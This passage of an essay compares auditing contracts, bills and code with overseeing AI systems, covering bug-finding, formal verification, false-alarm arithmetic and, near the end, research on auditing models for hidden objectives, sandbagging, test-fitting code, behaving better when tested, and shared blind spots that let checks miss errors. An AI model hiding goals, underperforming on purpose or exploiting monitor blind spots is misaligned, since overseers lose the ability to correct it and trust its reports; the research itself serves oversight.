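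Fixes were harder to confirm than flaws. Zhang and colleagues asked two simple AI agents, both using a model from early 2025, to patch each flaw, given an input that triggered it. The researchers tested the patches automatically, then had two people check them independently.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automatic tests | Of these, flaws with a patch that people also accepted |
|---|---|---|
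| Claude Code, a general coding agent | 53 | 33 |
| A specialised patching agent | 57 | 31 |

Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others changed the program's behavior in ways no test covered. Writing all the patches cost about $340 in model fees, while checking them took two weeks of human work. The automatic test made reports of flaws easy to trust, but it couldn't show that a fix was right.

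The competition's results favour detection, provided a simple check can confirm each finding. A crash can confirm a software flaw, but a flawed contract gives no such signal. The organisers, who filled the drafters' role, also made detection easier. They modelled most of the planted flaws on past accidental ones and wanted some to be easy to find. A few flaws imitated backdoors but carried a label that identified them.

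### Accidental bugs, hidden flaws and slow repairs

AI models have become much better at finding accidental bugs since then, and repairs haven't kept up. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to look for security flaws using AI. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, tallied the outcomes of the project's 26,153 findings after about five months.

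| Status of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Claimed by Anthropic | 26,153 |
| Entered in its public disclosure ledger | 2,736 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Withdrawn | 245 |

At 202 repairs every five months, clearing the ledger alone would take more than five years. The pace will probably rise, because many of the reports were recent and fixes take time. But Schneier predicted this pattern for tax law, and it has appeared even in software, where patches are supposed to be quick. AI-written reports can also overwhelm the volunteers who maintain a program. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, people had never checked most of the bugs Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found, and the model's own ratings would have put some of the wrong ones first.

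Meanwhile, attackers can use similar models. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn 50 known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks, giving each model five attempts per flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of its 250 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 181. The test started from crashes that were already known, and it removed some of the browser's other protections, so real attacks would be harder. Even so, such models make slow repairs more dangerous, since an attacker may need much less skill to exploit a publicly known flaw.

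These results are mostly weak evidence about deliberate concealment, because nobody had tried to hide the bugs from an auditor. *Logic bugs*, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it ought to work, may be a better guide. For example, a hospital's program might show a patient's record to the wrong doctor without any error message. Someone hiding a flaw would have good reason to choose this kind, because automatic tools mostly look for crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. This is encouraging for auditors, since it suggests that they may not need elaborate tools for every kind of flaw. But these bugs were still accidents, unlike the flaws planted in Engels and colleagues' code game.

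### What the XZ Utils backdoor gave away

In February 2024, somebody using the name "Jia Tan" tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a file-compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) presents the case as a challenge to open-source software's old assumption that every contributor means well. Anybody could read the project's source code, but nobody discovered the backdoor that way.

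In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were slower and used more processing power than they should. He traced the problem to malicious code in XZ Utils, a program he hadn't been auditing. Some of that code was missing from the source text that reviewers would normally have read, so even a perfect reader of that text could not have seen the whole scheme.

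The case supports the view that how the contest is arranged matters more than capability. The drafter had worked hard to look trustworthy and to write changes that reviewers would accept, but the program still did not run at its usual speed. Watching how the program behaved gave the auditor a second source of evidence, which the drafter also had to control.

However, the discovery was partly luck, because Freund might never have looked if the backdoor had run faster. A backdoor that responds only to its owner can also behave normally in every test other people think of, so the crash-hunting tools of the AI Cyber Challenge would be of little use against one. Nobody can tell from one famous discovery how many less noticeable backdoors are still in use.

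A hospital can't run a contract before signing it, but its auditor can work through hypothetical cases. Suppose a ventilator fails on a Saturday night and the supplier won't agree in writing that the fault is critical. To work out who has to come and by when, the auditor would have to look up the definition of "critical fault" on page 71, even if it had no reason to suspect the definitions. An auditor reading for suspicious wording might never check that page, because the wording there isn't suspicious.

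### Proof instead of inspection

Testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. Ten bytes can form about 10²⁴ different inputs, and a machine testing a million of them every second would need about 38 billion years to finish. *Formal verification* covers every possible input at once by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property.

Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build other software. The project, a collaboration with the company Theorem, took a few weeks. It started from existing fuzz tests, which try many inputs and check that none crashes the program. Claude had to prove that no input could crash it, and a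 separate program called Rocq then checked every step. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

No person could review 180 million lines, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model will have to try again. The checker is a small program, far less capable than the model. This is the clearest example of evaluation being easier than production. For the property that the proof covers, it removes the worry about a capability gap, because a more capable drafter can write a longer or stranger proof, but the proof must still be valid.

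Requiring the drafter to supply a proof of safety also gets around the limit that Cohen proved, because the auditor can refuse any program that comes without a proof and doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The result therefore supports both the case for detection and the view that rules matter most, because the program's writer now has to show that it is safe.

The proofs leave a lot out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the main limits:

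- They cover 239 particular ways into the libraries, not every use of them.
- They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.
- They assume a program that does one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of Linux.
- They show that the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, and do not rule out other bugs.

Anthropic also could not prove some of its targets, so the 123 libraries include only successes and don't show how often the method would work on a library chosen at random.

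The last limit in the list matters most for deliberate concealment. A program that quietly sent patients' records to a stranger could still satisfy the no-crash property. To rule that out, someone would have to write a rule about where records may go, then prove that the program obeys it. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof of this more specific kind, that anyone whose transaction a payment system accepts will be able to pay the fee. The proof took one person a month in July 2025, and the company now expects AI agents to do more than 95% of such a proof automatically.

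Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes the *specification*, the exact statement of what the program must do. Their employer sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this claim, but it is hard to dispute. A proof applies only to the specification and to the mathematical model of the machine, and either can be wrong. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about formal verification but finds little reassurance in the claim that a system is "formally verified", because such systems can still have bugs.

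Some of these gaps are closing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a whole Linux program on the type of processor used in most PCs and servers. Like Anthropic's proofs, it applies to the finished machine code rather than the source code, so the code it covers would include any flaw introduced after reviewers had read the source. This addresses one of the difficulties in the XZ Utils case.

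The checker can have flaws too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, September 2026) showed that a bug in Lean, a widely used alternative to Rocq, could make it display a very short false proof as correct. The bug was outside Lean's *kernel*, the small core that decides whether each step is valid, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Ilunga's team came across it while using an AI model to review code. Such a flaw is serious because a capable drafter could target it, but a small checker that everybody relies on is also much easier to audit than millions of lines of separate software.

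For the hospital, the equivalent of a specification might be a single sentence, such as "If a ventilator stops working, the supplier must repair it within four hours." The manager could read that sentence carefully, but no one will read all ninety pages of the contract that way. Contracts aren't written in a language that a proof checker can process, so the auditor would have to argue from the text that the contract guarantees this repair, which leaves more room for error. The hospital would also have to write the specification itself, including the definition of "stops working", because a supplier who wrote that definition could move its trick there from page 71.

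## Long documents, false alarms and the limits of human attention

The supplier doesn't need to disguise its definition on page 71 if the hospital's manager stops reading at page 30. Drafters have always been able to count on this. An AI auditor takes away part of that advantage, because it can read all ninety pages in a minute or so at very little cost. But AI models also have trouble with long documents, and people still have to check what the models report.

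### Harder reading in bad years

Companies listed on American stock exchanges file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The accounting researcher Feng Li asked in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence* (2008) whether these reports get harder to read when the news is bad. Li's 2006 draft of the study covers 55,719 reports filed between 1994 and 2004. It measures their length and their *Fog index*, which is

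0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

A text with 25-word sentences in which 20% of the words are long scores 18, and on the usual scale a score of 18 or higher means unreadable. The average annual report scored 19.4, compared with an average of 15.2 for Wall Street Journal editorials.

Companies that lost money wrote foggier reports than comparable profitable ones, but only by 0.16 points, which is like adding less than half a word to each sentence. Their reports were also about 20% longer. Li calls both differences small, though 20% of a typical report is more than 4,000 words. The stronger result is that profitable companies with foggier reports tended to have profits that didn't last as well. About five cents less of each extra dollar of profit recurred the following year when a report was at the foggy end of the middle half of the sample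 than when it was at the clear end.

It is harder to tell whether managers do this on purpose, since bad news may simply take longer to explain. The draft's abstract suggests that they may be hiding bad news, but the published abstract omits this. Li found a stronger link where managers held more unexercised stock options, and so had more to gain from a high share price, which is consistent with a motive to hide things. But Li found no sign that share prices failed to reflect what foggy reports implied, and writes in the draft that what managers gain from such reports "remains a puzzle".

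Later work has mostly made the innocent explanations more plausible. Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, point out that complex language can come from obfuscation or from useful technical detail, which have opposite effects on how much investors know. Siano and Wysocki report that earlier findings about readability are largely explained by how many numbers a text contains. Obfuscation also may not work very well. In a study described by the American Accounting Association (2017), researchers concluded that investors rely more on outside information when a disclosure is hard to read.

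All this is weak evidence of deliberate concealment. A Fog index would not help the hospital, because the definition on page 71 is short and clear. Rules requiring plain English may have only a brief effect. In Li's data, the typical report's Fog index fell just after the SEC required plainer English in some documents in 1998, but from 2003 it was higher than before, and reports got steadily longer throughout.

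### Writing for machines

The evidence that companies tailor their writing to readers is stronger for computer readers than for human ones. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied downloads of companies' filings, counting a download as a machine's if it came from an internet address that fetched filings in batches. They scored each filing on five features that make text easier for software to process. In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that filings with one standard deviation more expected machine downloads scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on these features. If both measures follow a bell curve, a filing with more expected machine downloads than 84% of filings would typically be more machine-readable than about 59% of them. They found no such link for downloads by people.

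Easier processing helps investors, and trading started sooner after filings that machines downloaded more. The change in tone is more worrying. For years, researchers had judged whether a text was positive or negative by counting words from a general-purpose Harvard dictionary. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published lists of words that are negative in finance, and many trading programs adopted them. Companies with many machine readers began to avoid the listed words only after 2011, and they did not start to avoid words from the Harvard dictionary in the same way. That timing is hard to explain unless companies were writing for the programs. The 2018 release of BERT, an early language model from Google, gave Cao and colleagues more evidence for this explanation. Managers at companies with many machine readers also sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, where software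 can analyse their voices.

Without lying, a company can replace a listed word with an unlisted one and report the same loss. A program that only counts listed words then underestimates the bad news. A modern language model is harder to fool this way because it can recognise a loss under many descriptions. But the drafters reacted to an auditing method as soon as it was public, and anyone who argues for sharing auditors' discoveries has to account for that.

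Companies also attach standard electronic labels to figures in their accounts so that software can compare them. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) cites emerging evidence that the labels companies choose are linked to how much their investors use AI. It also cites a test in which models were much better at identifying financial items than at matching them to the right detailed label. A mandatory label gives a drafter less freedom than prose does, but someone still has to check that the label is correct.

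### Finding a fact and using it

An AI model can read a warning, repeat it correctly when asked, and still ignore it in its conclusion. For *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) wrote one paragraph for each of twelve American companies about a risk, such as a loan condition the company had nearly broken. They inserted each paragraph into a short version of the company's filing and asked a model whether to buy or sell the shares. Then they surrounded the filing with unrelated accounting and legal text and asked again. They measured length in *tokens*, the pieces models divide text into, which are usually a little shorter than a word.

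| Total length in tokens | Effect of the warning on the model's probability of selling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3.2 points |
| 8,000 | +0.5 points |
| 32,000 | +0.1 points |
| 128,000 | +0.4 points |

At the two longest lengths, the warning had no more effect than a paragraph of irrelevant text. Yet when Liu and Liu asked the model directly about the risk at 128,000 tokens, it found the risk for all twelve companies. They saw the same gap with real warnings in twenty complete annual reports, and in models from three developers.

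The model in the table is small, and nobody would choose it to review an important contract. More capable models did better. A commercial model, asked for the chance that the company would default within a year, raised its answer by 6.1 points at the shortest length and 3.2 at the longest. That supports the case for detection, since greater capability reduced the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is gone. A hospital that tests its auditor by asking "What does page 71 say?" would get the right answer even from a model that gave page 71 no weight when judging the document.

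Letting the model reason for longer didn't restore the warning's effect. Splitting the document into chunks and summarising each one made things worse, because the summaries left the warning out. But restating the key facts about the risk just before the model's decision raised the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points. That is well over twice the effect in the short document, so the model may now have been giving the warning too much weight. The remedy also depends on knowing which risk to restate. The hospital could ask the model to restate every definition that affects a repair duty, but only if it already suspects that the definitions are the problem.

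Companies can make this worse, whether or not they mean to, by writing more. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) used a language model to sort what companies tell the SEC about AI. Passages about AI grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, but passages describing AI in actual use grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. People checked a sample of the model's decisions, and correcting for its errors raised the estimated share by nearly five percentage points, which is a big correction for a share of this size.

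### Reading a whole legal code

The federal laws in the United States Code run to about 33 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading them once would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Ho, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Code Rot*, recall that in the 1980s the Department of Justice spent two years trying to count the federal crimes and gave up. They describe how legal codes fill with provisions that are obsolete, unlawful or too tangled to follow, because legislators get credit for new laws and nobody has the job of maintaining old ones.

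Ho and colleagues built an AI tool for searching statutes and used it with the San Francisco City Attorney's Office to look for requirements that city bodies write reports. The resulting ordinance was more than 350 pages long and removed about a third of these requirements. The project succeeded at a task people had found almost impossible, but the researchers were searching for one kind of provision that they could name. AI is much better suited to that than to searching for anything harmful.

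General-purpose tools have done worse. Ho and colleagues cite a system that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, built to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Officials cancelled at least two dozen contracts because of its output. In a trial run at the housing department, a model misread regulations and wrongly flagged them as going beyond the statute.

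Ho and colleagues propose clearing out old law faster by creating new bodies to prepare large packages of revisions, which Congress would vote on without amendments. That could remove many loopholes at once, but legislators would be approving a very long document they couldn't change and probably wouldn't read, which is how the section on state AI laws got through the House. Such a package would need an auditor that did not work for the body preparing it.

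### When flaws are rare

Most documents have nothing hidden in them, so even a good auditor's alarms are unreliable. Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 documents, of which 1% contain a serious flaw, and flags 90% of the flawed documents and 5% of the rest. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed documents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean documents | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
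| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, a precision of about 15%. In general, if a share *p* of documents is flawed, recall is *r* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, precision is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, *f* affects precision far more than *r* does. If an auditor caught every flaw but its false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision would be only 17%. With 90% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, its precision would be 48%. The models that flagged nearly every contract in the CLAUSE tests were far from matching either result.

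Still, this auditor would be well worth having. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check an alarm, checking all 585 takes 195 hours, or a little over two hours for each real flaw found. Spending an hour on every document would take 10,000 hours. A document that raises no alarm has about a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, compared with one in 100 before the audit.

The lawyer who reviews the alarms is the weak point. Ten alarms in a row will all be false nearly one time in five, and a lawyer who has just dismissed ten may not check the eleventh carefully. If tired lawyers wrongly dismiss one real alarm in five, they and the auditor together catch 72 flaws instead of 90, and the auditor's test scores would not reflect the drop.

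A second auditor can help a lot. Suppose it is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If lawyers look only at documents that both auditors flag, they see 81 real flaws and about 25 false alarms. If they look at documents that either auditor flags, they see almost every flaw but have nearly twice as many alarms to check as with one auditor.

Now suppose the second auditor is a similar model, trained on much of the same text. If the first auditor wrongly flagged an odd but harmless clause, the second is likely to flag it too. Suppose the second repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms and confirms 87 of the 90 real ones.

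| Documents the lawyers check | Flawed | Clean | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first auditor | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Flagged by both, if independent | 81 | 25 | 76% |
| Flagged by both, if similar | 87 | 297 | 23% |
| Flagged by either, if independent | 99 | 965 | 9% |

The similar auditor also finds only three of the ten flaws that the first auditor missed, whereas an independent one would find nine. Models from different companies may be similar in this way, because shared training data can give them the same blind spots. A different kind of check, such as working through what happens if a ventilator fails on a Saturday night, is more likely to be independent.

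### Bills that take longer to repair than to write

The House Office of Legislative Counsel turns American legislators' ideas into bills. In August 2026, Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office drafts written with Claude and ChatGPT, and that its lawyers were struggling to keep up. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which drew on eight current and former officials. One person who had advised the office said that its lawyers take longer to repair an AI draft than they would to write the bill themselves.

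That comparison is one anonymous person's judgement, and nobody appears to have published timings. The growth in the office's workload is better documented. Gizmodo reports that requests rose 72% from 2023 to 2025, although it is unclear how much of the increase came from AI. In the 2023–2024 Congress, the office prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many more lawyers since 2019, but its lawyers' average experience has fallen by 22%, and 58% of them have served less than ten years.

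In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, by contrast, Decker found that members had widely adopted AI but were no more productive, and that the bills they proposed were no different. Both accounts can be right, because members never introduce most of the drafts the office prepares, but the lawyers still have to work on them.

Some of the mistakes in these drafts look very much like planted flaws, though nobody suggests the drafts were meant to deceive. According to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, AI drafts sometimes define "state" to mean only the fifty states, which would shut the District of Columbia and tribal nations out of federal programmes. The definition is clear, sits away from the clauses it affects, and denies a benefit to people who were supposed to get it. Lawyers deliberately used the same device when they altered statutes for Sadler and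 Sherburn's test.

Volume weakens review because correcting obvious mistakes takes time that reviewers need to find subtle ones. Suppose a lawyer has 40 hours to review ten bills and spends one hour on each correcting plain errors, leaving three hours per bill to work out what the definitions do. If the number of bills rises to 16 and the plain errors take two hours per bill, the lawyer has only half an hour per bill for the definitions. A definition planted by a lobbyist is now much less likely to be caught, even though neither person's skill has changed. If someone does notice it, the lobbyist can claim it was a chatbot's mistake.

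Reviewers also lose a source of information when staff have a model write a bill. The staff don't learn the subject as deeply, so they may be unable to explain what a clause is for. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) contrasts this with how Ward Hussey, the House's chief tax drafter in the mid-20th century, worked: he questioned staff about their policy choices before writing anything. The post says this method declined because of changes in Congress long before AI. It also suggests that AI could restore some of it if staff used a model to work through those questions rather than to produce finished text.

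The office has its own AI tool, which shows how a proposal would change existing law. If the tool can't determine where a change belongs, it returns an error instead of guessing. It would be useful for an auditor to do the same, because the lawyer would then know which passages are still unchecked.

Other governments use AI to read what they receive. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about water reform into themes in about two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. In Estonia, an AI error-finder built by a member of the public caught a mistake in gambling legislation that was costing the state about €2 million a month in lost tax. This is the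 best argument that AI weakens the drafter's old advantage, since a member of the public with a cheap tool can now find what a parliament missed. But Stokel-Walker also warns that people could use AI to overwhelm officials with plausible submissions and ready-made amendments.

### Bug reports that cost nothing to write

Volunteers who maintain open-source software already have to deal with many false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, described the problem in his July 2025 blog post *Death by a thousand slops*. About a fifth of the security reports curl was receiving were worthless AI-written text, and only about 5% of all reports that year had identified a genuine vulnerability. Each report took three or four people half an hour or more, which works out to at least 30 person-hours for each genuine vulnerability.

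Curl had been paying rewards for genuine reports, so someone with a chatbot could send many guesses and lose nothing when they were wrong. In January 2026, Stenberg announced that the project would stop paying. This removes the reason to send guesses, but it also gives skilled people less reason to look for flaws.

Better reports only partly solve the problem, because even a correct report needs someone to write and test a repair, as the backlog from Project Glasswing showed. The most helpful reports are those a person can check quickly, such as one that comes with an input that crashes the program. The hospital could similarly have its auditor attach to every alarm a short example in which the contract fails, with the clauses that cause the failure. For the definition on page 71, the example would take three or four sentences, and the manager could check it without a lawyer.

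## How far the comparison holds for overseeing AI systems

A hospital can't find out what its supplier would have written for a different hospital, but people overseeing an AI drafter can, by asking for the contract again with one detail changed. They can also question the model about its answer, retrain it, and examine the calculations inside it, which is more than a human tax adviser would accept.

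Suppose an AI drafter slips a bad definition into 5% of its contracts, and the auditor notices such a definition only 10% of the time. The chance of catching the drafter from one contract is 0.5%. If the overseers have it write 1,000 contracts, and the auditor's chances on each are independent, they will catch it at least once with probability

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

### What access to a model adds

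Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of examination in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue high scores in training in ways its developers wouldn't want, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result is encouraging, but four teams and one model are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps.

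Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a slight preference for one country's interests. The investigator questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

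| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Also having the model continue a piece of raw text | about 35% |
| The same, with a helper model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Also adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that look inside the models raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made no difference or lowered it slightly on harder groups. When the investigator steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads. The exceptions include one group where the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 14 with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, but two tools that never looked inside the model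 did slightly better.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often had good evidence but didn't know how to interpret it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the tests. A tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. It could easily check a suspicion but had trouble coming up with the right one, and the hospital has the same difficulty with its ninety pages.

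Training a system against its own auditor can teach it to hide. The investigator's average success across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. These figures may overstate its ability, since it had ten guesses and every model had something to find. The test doesn't measure how often it would accuse a harmless model.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

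Britain's AI Security Institute included harmless models in an audit of *sandbagging*, in which a model conceals its true ability by doing badly on tests. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models. Two sandbagged, and three were harmless but had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which was which. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Tools that read the models' internal activity flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, and the team found it hard to know when to trust them.

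The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They still classified only two of the five correctly, but training on a single correct worked answer was enough to make both sandbaggers show their full ability. The harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof. Similarly, a clause that keeps the repair duty in force regardless of the definitions would protect the hospital even if nobody found page 71.

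Taylor and colleagues warn that their sandbagging models may have been easier to fix than real ones, because they had trained the models to do badly unless a password was present. A model that does badly for reasons of its own might resist retraining more. The fix also requires correct answers to train on, which overseers may not have for work beyond their ability.

### A drafter that may notice the test

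Unlike a contract, which reads the same whether or not anyone is auditing it, an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Recent models seem to do this more. In one set of audits of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model found internal evidence in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

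That omission matters a lot for the 1,000 practice contracts. If the drafter recognised a random 43% of them as tests and did not cheat on those, the overseers would still catch it about 94% of the time on the other 570. If it recognised every test in which it would otherwise have cheated, they would never catch it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this kind of awareness may be more common than the company believes.

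### Shared blind spots

An AI overseer trained on much of the same text as the system it checks may share its blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how similar models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two accurate models will agree most of the time anyway. If each is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. An existing measure corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *o*, with the agreement expected by chance, *e*:

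(*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

If the two models actually agree on 94% of the questions, the measure is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67. Zero means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and one means they always agree. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each answer.

In this example, both models are wrong on 7% of questions. Two less accurate models, each right 80% of the time but with unrelated mistakes, would both be wrong on only 4%. A writer and a checker can therefore both become more accurate while missing more errors together.

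Goel and colleagues found a trend in this direction. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. We can't tell from this trend alone whether the overlap grows fast enough to cancel the gain in accuracy.

Similar models also judge each other more leniently. When nine AI judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, they gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family, but 67% from an unrelated model that was clearly more accurate on the same questions.

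These are correlations, based on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old. The models' mistakes were also unintentional. A drafter that is trying to hide something might do better against an auditor like itself, because it could predict what that auditor would miss, as Kirchner and colleagues suspected of their prover. Overseers can look for an auditor that differs from the system it checks, but if the most capable models are the most alike, they may have to accept a weaker one. Developers don't always use a different auditor. Anthropic's report on the risks of Claude models, for example, includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

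### Penalties and standards

The supplier has money and customers to lose if the hospital catches it. An AI model has neither, and nobody knows whether the prospect of retraining or retirement would restrain it the way a fine restrains a firm. If it wouldn't, the deterrence calculation no longer applies, and an auditor that catches 30% of flaws stops only those 30%. A government can give the developer a reason to be careful by fining it, but the developer may know no more than anyone else about what its model is hiding.

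Catching an AI model cheating can achieve much more than catching a supplier, because the developer can withdraw or retrain every copy of the model, while a court that punishes one supplier leaves the others unchanged. This helps the overseer considerably, as long as the developer is willing to give up a product it has paid for and the retraining removes the behaviour instead of hiding it.

Tax inspectors also know what a return claims and what the law requires. AI auditors mostly lack both kinds of knowledge, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. Lawyers who disagree about what a contract means at least agree on how to find out, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on a test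 of a model's intentions may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

### When the overseer is the weaker side

Most contests over documents are between near equals, since both sides, such as a hospital and its supplier, can buy the same AI model. Future overseers may have to check a system more capable than they are, so the capability gap matters more to them than whether drafters or auditors gain more from each improvement in AI. Nested oversight is one proposal for dealing with that gap.

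In most laboratory audits so far, the auditor has been more capable than the model it examines, the reverse of the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. The investigator in AuditBench was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer and more capable than the Llama 3.3 models it examined in the main tests. It still failed more than half the time when it could only converse with them.

Goel and colleagues offer some hope for weaker overseers. They trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, and the larger models gained more when the two had initially made different mistakes. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the small supervisors were right only 79.2% of the time. Evidently, a supervisor can teach a model that ends up better than the supervisor. But the supervisors had been specially trained for each task and started out more accurate than their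 students, so this doesn't show what happens when the overseer is worse from the start.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has judged a real case. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from *misalignment*, meaning models acting on aims their developers didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

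This is rather like telling the hospital that its contract is probably safe because the supplier's lawyer isn't clever enough to hide anything. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of the auditor's skill, and it would no longer reassure the hospital if the supplier hired a better lawyer.

How much a clean test result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous depends heavily on the test methods. Suppose that chance is 10% before testing, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers it to about 0.6% if the tests would catch a dangerous model 95% of the time, but only to 7.2% if they would catch it 30% of the time.

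METR's earlier agreement with Anthropic rested on similar grounds. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied partly on limited capabilities, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) relied partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Both are reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but neither would apply to a much more capable model that was waiting for a better opportunity.

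The limits on capability may already be weakening. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

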